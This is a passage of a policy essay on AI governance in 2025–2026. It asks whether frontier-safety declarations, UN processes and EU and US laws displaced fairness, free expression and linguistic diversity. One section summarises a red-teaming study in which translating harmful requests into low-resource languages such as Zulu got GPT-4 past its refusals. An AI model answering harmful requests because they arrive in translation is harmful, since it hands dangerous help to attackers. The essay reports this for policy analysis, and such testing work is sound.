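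The text is better on participation. The leaders wanted stronger oversight that would not leave poorer countries even further behind in sharing AI's benefits. This addresses inequality between states, but a person in a country with excellent access could still be excluded if no model handles their language well.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission supported the call at its launch. They included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa and ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but nobody from Latin America. Within days, 26 countries supported it, though not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). By 20 November, 32 countries did, as UN News reported in *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), republished by Global Issues.

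Other governments in the Global Majority were warier of the new emphasis. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, who took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, was blunter: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Both worried about losing access to the technology, which is a different concern from bias or free expression. A government can want powerful AI for its economy and also use it to censor its citizens, so Global Majority governments' objections are not a reliable guide to what rights groups in those countries want.

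The call is a list of requests in which no leader promises to pass a law or pay for an evaluator. Its strongest word, "mandatory", applies to testing that companies are supposed to build into their own protocols.

### Macron's second Paris text

Macron had promoted opportunity in February 2025, but at a meeting he hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, he spoke of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). About 50 people took part in person or by video, including heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed on a declaration, which Macron's office published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

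The list of signatories grew. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 20 November, 17 states and 10 developers had endorsed the call. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

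The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They affirmed that everyone who develops or uses AI is responsible according to their role. They also agreed to share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems.

Transparency and accountability, two of the five values, are prominent here. Developers committed to disclosing their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks", and the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations and create a public repository. Accountability has its own section. The other three values are much less prominent, as a comparison with the Bletchley Declaration and the Finnish and Norwegian call shows.

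| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Finnish and Norwegian call, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | On the list of values, and again for frontier developers | Oversight and independent evaluation | A principle for everyone involved, with liability for "large-scale damages" |
| Transparency | On the list of values, and again for frontier developers | Open safety protocols and shared incident reports | Disclosure of limits and risks, and published evaluations |
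| Freedom of expression | Implied by "fundamental freedoms" | Implied by international law | Protection for whistleblowers only |
| Non-discrimination | Fairness and bias mitigation | Implied by international law | Absent |
| Cultural diversity | Absent, but support for developing countries | Absent, but access for all regions | Absent, but evaluation methods for "different regions" |

Accountability also has a limited meaning in the Paris Call. Governments recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, to protect the people affected and to give companies "legal certainty". If a hiring system wrongly rejected thousands of people, that might count as large-scale damage, but a single wrongful rejection would not. The promise to protect whistleblowers covers concerns about "systemic risks", so an employee who reports that a model treats dialect speakers unfairly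 may not be protected.

The verbs show how firm each promise is. Developers "commit" to install mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training, and governments "commit" to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. But governments only "recognize the need" for clear liability laws, and developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download. People whom AI has already harmed therefore got one of the weakest promises in the text, as did those who fear that criminals will misuse open models.

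Safety campaigners were also dissatisfied. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The safety regime is voluntary and two of the largest developers haven't joined, so it is hard to argue that a strong safety regime has pushed fairness aside.

Canada's version of the declaration names four civil society signatories: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. The first three work on AI safety, and none of the four mainly campaigns against discrimination or for free expression. People who work on those subjects would probably have noticed that the text omitted both. The declaration was also open to revision. In Canada's version, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the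 French and Dutch versions add verification. If somebody could add a word at that stage, somebody could also have added a short clause on human rights, though it might have lost the declaration some signatures.

The Bletchley Declaration is some evidence that including fairness and human rights in the 2026 texts wouldn't have lost many supporters. In 2023, the United States and China both accepted a text that covered catastrophic harm and also named fairness, bias and human rights. Neither country backed the narrower texts of 2026. RUSI suggested after the 2025 summit that governance aimed specifically at security risks might be more practical, and the 2026 texts may have been narrower for that reason. But governments have changed since Bletchley, and the Trump administration might have refused either kind of text.

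### What was lost when safety returned

The record of the four summits and two calls partly fits the critics' prediction. The 2025 Paris statement gave more space to inclusion and linguistic diversity and less to safety, and neither text from autumn 2026 mentions fairness or bias. Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed both the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions bias, and the Paris Call, which doesn't. The timing also fits, because the omissions followed a summer of alarming incidents with frontier models.

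It is harder to show that fairness received less attention or money than it would have without the alarm. The leaders' calls did not replace a meeting about rights. The leaders were also writing about one kind of AI model, so they had little reason to cover fairness across AI. It would be evidence of a real loss if somebody had cut a passage on discrimination from an earlier draft, or if a government had cancelled a programme on bias to pay for evaluations, but neither has come to light.

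On 10 November, the day after the Paris Call, the French presidency published the *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter on AI and children from a coalition for their rights and protection. The programme of a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, two weeks later included a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Governments were therefore paying more attention to rights and inclusion that month than the Paris Call alone suggests. Children's safety is an unusually popular cause, though, and a charter about it does little for adults who face discrimination.

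Security policy could plausibly explain the omissions instead. The Paris Call has "security" in its title, lists cyberattacks and weapons first among the dangers, and refers to a meeting of the UN Security Council in September. Security officials would probably have written a similar text even if nobody had warned about a machine takeover. But three AI safety organisations endorsed the Call, which also mentions loss of control, so safety advocates had some part in the result. The published documents don't show how much of the wording came from each group.

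The evidence is stronger against the idea that fairness would flourish if safety went away. Leaders gave safety less prominence at the summits in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi. The values that critics defend, such as non-discrimination, appeared in the summits' themes and wording and attracted some philanthropic money, but gained no binding commitments. Commercial opportunity gained more from the change.

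Switzerland will host the next large summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

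## The United Nations: access, human rights and cultural diversity

Almost every state has a seat at the United Nations, and most members are developing countries, so one would expect cultural diversity to get more support there than it did at Bletchley Park or at Macron's meeting in November 2026.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two years before the first AI safety summit. One of its four values is "ensuring diversity and inclusiveness". Its principles include safety and security as well as fairness, transparency and accountability, so the document already combined ethics with a broad form of safety.

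The chapter on culture is more detailed than anything in the summit declarations. It encourages states to use AI to preserve their heritage, including endangered and indigenous languages, and to examine how translation software and voice assistants affect human language. The fear is that people will use small languages and dialects less, and that some will die out.

Governments report on what they have done about a UNESCO recommendation, but it is not a treaty, and they face no penalty for doing nothing. Dozens of governments have started or completed UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, research and infrastructure. The questionnaire helps a government find its gaps, but completing it does not require the government to fund datasets in minority languages.

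In May 2026, the Group of 77 and China (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, was still asking countries to analyse AI's risks "based on the UNESCO principles", which suggests that this was not yet normal practice. The bloc also said that voluntary approaches alone were not enough. States chose to make the Recommendation voluntary a year before ChatGPT came out, so the safety debate can't be the reason for that choice. At most, the debate later drew people and money away from carrying out the Recommendation.

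### Seven themes and a scientific panel

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, the UN's members decided to set up two bodies on AI. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

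The resolution prescribes seven themes for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- how well different approaches to governance work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Negotiators had most of this list by June 2025, and their later additions concerned access. A draft from the United Nations (2025) contains the first six themes in nearly the same words, except that the theme on capacity was just "capacity gaps". In the final text that theme runs to 41 words and refers to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills in developing countries. Human rights and transparency made up two of the six themes in June and two of the seven in August, so their share fell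 slightly, but they lost nothing of substance, and the theme on safety didn't grow.

The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI. This limit excludes autonomous weapons, but not police use of AI to watch protesters.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel publishes one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

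The interviews with Bengio and Ressa in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) show how broad the Panel's subject is. Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Ressa was more concerned about the lies that social media algorithms spread, and said that people who can't tell fact from fiction can't have a democracy.

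When Bengio's team left bias out of the 2026 safety report, they named this Panel as one of the bodies that consider rights and fairness. The Panel has done at least some of that work. Aneja and Gupta write in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that its preliminary report repeatedly discusses AI's effects on human rights, the concentration of power and the environment. The Panel also questioned whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies to account, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). But Aneja and Gupta think the Panel seldom identified the companies, governments and decisions responsible for the harms it described.

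### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also gives over 4,200 participants. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. On either count, the meeting was far more representative than the Bletchley Park summit.

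The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, later noted that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He presumably meant discussions outside the UN, since the General Assembly had already adopted several resolutions on AI. El Salvador and Estonia provided the co-chairs, and the United States stayed away. Aneja and Gupta report that over half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa.

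The organisers grouped the themes into four sessions: AI's opportunities and implications, including cultural and linguistic ones; access and capacity; safe and trustworthy AI; and human rights. In April, the Group of 77 and China had praised the co-chairs' efforts to avoid simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are small. However, the timetable on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows the session on culture and language at the same time as the one on access, and the safety session at the same time as the one on human rights. A government with only one AI expert in Geneva had to choose one session from each pair. Safety and rights therefore competed directly for attendance, but this was a small conflict that affected both, and a longer meeting would have solved it.

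Afterwards the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement, which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so investment and cooperation are essential.
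- Everyone must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially the protection of children.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Human rights therefore got a place of their own while frontier safety did not, the opposite of what one would expect if the critics were right. But the wording favours access, since the co-chairs called investment and access to technology "essential" and said only that human rights should be "considered".

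Five coalitions of civil society groups, including MAP-AI, found the treatment of human rights uneven. In a report published by the Global Network Initiative, they complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that governments had few chances to talk directly with other participants. They wanted states to treat AI governance as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one". They also asked for a way for people to challenge decisions that AI systems make about them, and for minimum accuracy standards for each demographic group when hospitals, courts and welfare offices use AI.

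The coalitions did not see safety as a rival. They proposed that governments ban or suspend a list of AI uses that includes mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, as well as systems that make it meaningfully easier to create biological, chemical or nuclear threats. Like CCG and GNI in their submission to the Dialogue, they wanted safety defined more broadly, and they described sexual deepfakes as "safety failures in their own right".

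### What the Group of 77 left out

EJIL: Talk! reports that the statement of the Group of 77 and China in Geneva does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building also left human rights out of their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law". The article concludes that governments disagree on whether the world needs a rights-based approach to AI, and that universal access to the technology is the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

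However, the full statement by the Group of 77 and China also called transparency, accountability and "safeguards against bias and discrimination" essential. Two months earlier, in a session on safety and human rights, the bloc had said that AI should respect human rights. Uruguay's delegation delivered the bloc's full statement, but mentioned human rights when speaking for itself. A statement from a bloc this large reflects what its members could agree to emphasise, so it is a poor guide to any one member's views.

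| | 8 May, on AI's implications and divides | 13 May, on safety and human rights | 6–7 July, at the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights by name | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Transparency and accountability | Concern about "lack of transparency" | Essential, with stronger accountability for companies | Essential |
| Non-discrimination | Safeguards against discrimination, bias and exclusion | AI should not reinforce existing inequalities | Safeguards against bias and discrimination |
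| Freedom of expression | Concern about surveillance and manipulation | Absent | Absent, but support for "information integrity, tolerance and respect" |
| Cultural diversity | A paragraph on languages, heritage and indigenous knowledge | AI should reflect diverse cultures and languages | Absent |
| Loss of control or weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Cultural diversity is the topic most clearly dropped between May and July. On 8 May, the bloc's diplomats warned that systems trained mostly on a few languages could contribute to "cultural homogenization", and asked for support for multilingual AI and local data. None of that is in the July statement, whose four priorities are capacity-building, financing, practical implementation and coordination within the UN. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since culture was on the agenda on 8 May and the July statement was a general one. Even so,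 the bloc chose to focus its short July statement on development.

One government may also use "information integrity" to mean action against fabricated election videos, while another may use it to mean deleting its critics' posts. Freedom of expression would help distinguish the two, but it has the least support of any value in the table.

Other participants did defend human rights. The Freedom Online Coalition, which now has 41 member countries, warned of growing threats to freedom of expression and called for AI governance firmly anchored in human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. Campaigners in developing countries also objected to choosing between rights and development. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that two coalitions called for a "South-led AI paradigm" that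 would promote development, human rights and the environment together.

Governments had reasons to put development first. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could come to depend on foreign systems, including some trained on the countries' own data. A ministry that rents such a system may have no power to inspect it or correct its errors. In that case, better access to computing power and skills would also help with accountability.

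### The General Assembly in September

In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues. Jahangir and Hendrix collected the positions of 11 governments outside China and the Western countries that lead in AI.

At a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, Pakistan's foreign minister warned about gatekeeping, in which a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. Suppose a future agreement allowed only models that had passed a costly evaluation, and only American and Chinese companies could afford one. The rule might make the models safer, but it would also protect those companies from competitors in countries such as Pakistan or Nigeria.

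Nigeria's vice-president, Shettima, objected more broadly to putting risk first. He refused to give in to "paranoia" and argued that people can use AI to wage war but also to transform healthcare, education and farming. The leaders of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo warned that the digital divide could turn into an AI divide. Congo and South Africa reminded other governments that AI hardware depends on minerals from Africa, which gives both countries something to bargain with.

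Several governments wanted a say in the rules as well as access. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every state should have a chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all. India's foreign minister instead stressed each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own priorities.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI preemptively and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. Of the 11 positions, his would do the most direct damage to accountability, one of the five values, because limited liability could leave an injured person with less compensation. Milei justified it by the freedom to innovate, so this threat comes from deregulation and not from fear of catastrophe.

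None of the quoted passages concerns discrimination or free expression, and only South Korea's mentions culture, as one of several areas where everyone should benefit from AI. Jahangir and Hendrix chose short extracts, so the leaders may have raised these subjects elsewhere in their speeches. Still, when these governments resisted the emphasis on frontier risk, they mostly cited access and sovereignty.

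### Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November, two weeks after the Paris Call. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended. The organisers devoted a roundtable to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, unlike the leaders who launched the autumn's two calls.

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable. She reasoned that a country that can't understand and oversee AI systems can't protect its own people, 谭 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave figures that support this. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A faulty or malicious AI system can reach another country in seconds, and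 many countries have nobody to deal with it.

Mottley also applied the argument to accountability. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to buy a company's models only if it had a "kill switch" to cut them off in an emergency. These measures would make companies answerable to small states, but they would not by themselves make the government of Barbados, or any other buyer, answerable to a citizen it had treated unfairly using AI.

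Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk and asked member states to develop it within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice. Countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Gill had explained beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

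The summit's main document is the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks and support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. The article doesn't mention discrimination, free expression or redress, but Xinhua is a state news agency in a country that censors its press, so it might not have reported any discussion of them.

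The Finnish government, which had launched one of the autumn's calls on frontier models, described the main message in similar terms. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, the message was that people should develop AI in a human-centric and well-governed way and share its benefits more evenly. The meeting evidently covered both access and frontier safety without much difficulty.

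They can still conflict. In a video message to the summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. This would give a voluntary text some force, but it could also become the gatekeeping Pakistan had warned about if the principles proved too expensive for a small developer in a poor country to follow.

### Safety tests in other languages

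Mottley's argument is easiest to check by testing models. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples, most of which are in a few widely used languages. The model may have learned enough of a less common language to understand and answer a request in it. If the refusal training doesn't carry over to that language, a tester who asks only in English will record a refusal and won't discover that the model answers the same request in the other language.

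For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests from a standard test set into other languages, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded with 79% of them. These percentages don't describe newer models, but UN News reported at the Bridgetown summit that models can still be less safe in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. A brief that the UN's scientific panel released the day before the summit recommends that countries test models in their own languages to find where they are unsafe.

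Even people who worry only about catastrophe therefore have a reason to care about how AI systems handle Zulu, because someone who doesn't speak the language can use free translation software to request weapon instructions in it. This is good evidence that linguistic diversity and safety can support each other, and a safety institute that hired Zulu speakers would serve both.

The overlap is limited. A tester could confirm that a model refuses to explain nerve gas in Zulu without checking whether it gives Zulu speakers worse medical advice. A translated test also keeps its writers' assumptions. A list of prejudices compiled by Americans may cover race thoroughly but omit caste, and translating the list into Hindi will not fix the omission. The five coalitions in Geneva asked for "localized evaluations" for this sort of reason. They also asked for research money so that people in multilingual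 societies could produce the evidence themselves. In 2021, UNESCO's members wanted, among other things, to keep languages alive, and safety tests do not help with that.

### Whether access displaced rights

Aneja and Gupta think the UN's enthusiasm for access led it to neglect harder questions. They criticise the "techno-developmentalist" assumption that more AI is always desirable, and point out that the sessions on opportunities and capacity came before those on safety and human rights. In their view, this obscures who profits when a risky technology spreads, and whether it helps development at all. Participants largely left out domestic surveillance, which the resolution would have allowed them to discuss.

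The order of sessions is weak evidence, but the rest of the record supports the same conclusion. Access gained the most words in the final negotiations on resolution 79/325, the Group of 77's priorities in July concerned access, and access was the main request in Bridgetown. Catastrophic risk doesn't appear in any of the bloc's three statements from May and July, so it can't have displaced cultural diversity there. Despite the emphasis on access, human rights formally remain one of the Dialogue's seven themes. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have to seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance. Their text will be better evidence of those priorities than any speech, because negotiators will have to decide what to leave out.

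The focus on access explains the treatment of cultural diversity better than it explains the treatment of free expression. Developing countries' governments have good reason to support their own languages, and they did so at length when the subject came up. In short statements, they put money and computing power first. More access could even repair the damage, since building a good model in a Caribbean creole requires data and chips. But a government could also use its share of a regional chip pool to run English-language chatbots.

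Free expression had little support from the Group of 77 even in May, when there was time to discuss it. A more likely reason is national sovereignty, which the bloc insisted on in all three statements. Governments that monitor or censor their citizens would have resisted a commitment to free expression whatever else was on the agenda.

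## Laws in Europe and the United States

Laws matter more than declarations to someone whom an AI system has treated unfairly, because a government can ignore a UN statement, but a company that breaks a law may have to pay. Since 2025, as the critics would predict, duties about catastrophic risk have come into force in the EU and California, while lawmakers have postponed, narrowed or repealed several duties about discrimination.

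| | Duties about catastrophic risk | Duties about discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Workplace rules under civil rights law since October 2025, but a broader bill vetoed that month |
| New York | Start in January 2027 | Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City since 2023 |
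| Illinois | Start in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | In force for employers since January 2026 |
| Colorado | No frontier law | Passed in 2024, repealed in May 2026 before they took effect |
| US Congress | Three main proposals, none of them law | None passed |

### Capabilities and uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It regulates some AI systems based on their use and some models based on their capabilities.

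The uses that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and some companies must also assess how such a system will affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

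Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document their models and respect copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These are large-scale risks specific to such models, including harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and security.

Both sets of duties can apply to one product. Suppose a small firm builds a CV-screening program on top of a general-purpose model that tends to rate women lower. The firm has the duties for high-risk uses, but it can see little of how the developer trained the model. Requiring the developer to look for discrimination would address the problem at its source and help every other firm that builds on the model.

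### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

A Code of Practice details the duties on general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission and finished it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the Code concerns safety. The March 2025 draft had two commitments on transparency and copyright for all providers and 16 on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

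The experts drafting the Code downgraded discrimination in stages. The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration" and put fundamental rights in the latter group. The third moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes. This left only four risks for every signatory to assess, and the final Code has the same four: "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear", "cyber offence", "loss of control" and "harmful manipulation".

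The experts seem to have made the change for legal reasons. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), attributes it to a narrow interpretation of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if it results from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination doesn't qualify under this interpretation because even a crude model can discriminate, whereas a model has to be very capable to help design a pathogen.

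CDT replies that the Act itself gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks it means. The Act's lead negotiators also objected to the draft in a public letter to the Commission. A practical argument also supports their position. A leading model's discrimination may be no worse in any single case than a weak model's, but thousands of firms build on the leading model, so its bias reaches far more people.

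Making a risk optional affects other parts of the Code. Civil society groups that took part in the drafting pointed out in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen to identify. A provider could also argue that it needn't tell other developers about risks it hadn't selected. The firm with the CV program might then learn nothing about how the model treats women.

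The final text is somewhat better than the third draft. Signatories must assess the four listed risks and consider whether there are others, including risks to fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that "important provisions on fundamental rights" had made it into the final version, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. A company still has a lot of room to conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but it can't conclude that about cyberattacks.

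This is the best evidence in European law that a safety framework displaced fairness. The earlier drafts show how discrimination would have been treated, and the reason for removing it was close to the one Domino and Weedon criticise, which treats risk as a property of the model. Lack of space was at most a minor reason, since adding a fifth compulsory risk would not have meant dropping any of the other four.

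It is less clear that people who fear catastrophe wanted this result. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups, and his safety report, published two months before the third draft, had a section on bias. Companies also had a reason to want a short list of compulsory risks, because each one means more tests. Benifei said providers had obtained "important concessions", and he and four other members of the Parliament accused the Commission of allowing late changes that cut public transparency and weakened the rules on assessing and mitigating risk. Those changes would have hurt safety as well as rights.

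### The Digital Omnibus

The omission from the Code mattered less while the duties on high-risk uses were due to start soon. Those duties would have required the firm with the CV program to deal with bias from 2 August 2026, whatever its supplier had done. The EU postponed them a week before that date.

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for hiring, credit and policing, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

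The official reason was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which adds that work on the standards is continuing. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Legislators chose a fixed timetable instead, so the duties will not start early even if the standards are ready early.

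Industry had been asking for a delay for a year. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written the EU's report on competitiveness, called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission published its proposal in November.

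The executives also wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, but those duties began to apply in August 2025 as planned. The same companies opposed both sets of rules on the same grounds of cost and competitiveness, and succeeded only against the set that protects job applicants and borrowers. One likely reason is that the Code was finished just in time, while the standards for high-risk systems were late.

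Work on safety could have contributed indirectly to the delay. The Commission's AI Office supervised work on the Code while the Commission was also due to give companies guidelines on high-risk systems. If managers moved staff from the guidelines to the Code, concern about frontier models would have set back work on fairness. Staffing records could settle this, but none showing such a move have come to light. A move would also explain only part of the delay, because separate European standards bodies write the standards.

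Parts of the Omnibus help the people whom the delay harms. It extends the legal basis on which companies may process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps because a company can't easily check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to that group. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their explicit consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

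Europe's older laws against discrimination still apply, so an employer who rejects women because a program recommends it is breaking the law. However, until December 2027 a rejected applicant will not have the records and checks that would have made it easier to prove why she was rejected.

### A human rights treaty

Treaties have gone further on human rights than on AI safety. No binding treaty deals specifically with frontier AI, but in September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, provide remedies and manage risks.

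The convention takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

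More parties have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention than have ratified it. The first 11 parties listed alphabetically in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* run from Albania to Liechtenstein and include Canada, Israel and Japan. Of these, only the EU had ratified the convention, and the database gave no date for its entry into force. Governments were still signing in the summer of 2026, including Albania in June, so they had not abandoned the convention when frontier safety returned to the agenda.

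The convention is weaker on companies than on governments. A party can either apply the convention's rules to private firms or promise other suitable measures, and Ukraine chose other measures when it signed. This compromise, which governments reached in 2024, could leave someone rejected by a private employer's AI system with little help from the treaty.

### Frontier laws in three states

In the United States, most new AI law comes from the states. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

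California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue over $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

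These laws do little for someone who suffers discrimination, mainly because of how they define harm. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A screening program that wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants would cause no physical injury or property damage, so the developer would have no duty under the law to report it.

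A narrow definition also makes a law easier to pass. Only a handful of rich companies train frontier models, and they already publish safety frameworks of some kind. A law against algorithmic discrimination affects every bank, hospital, landlord and employer that uses software to make decisions, so it has many more potential opponents, including small businesses that legislators like to protect.

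### The repeal of Colorado's AI Act

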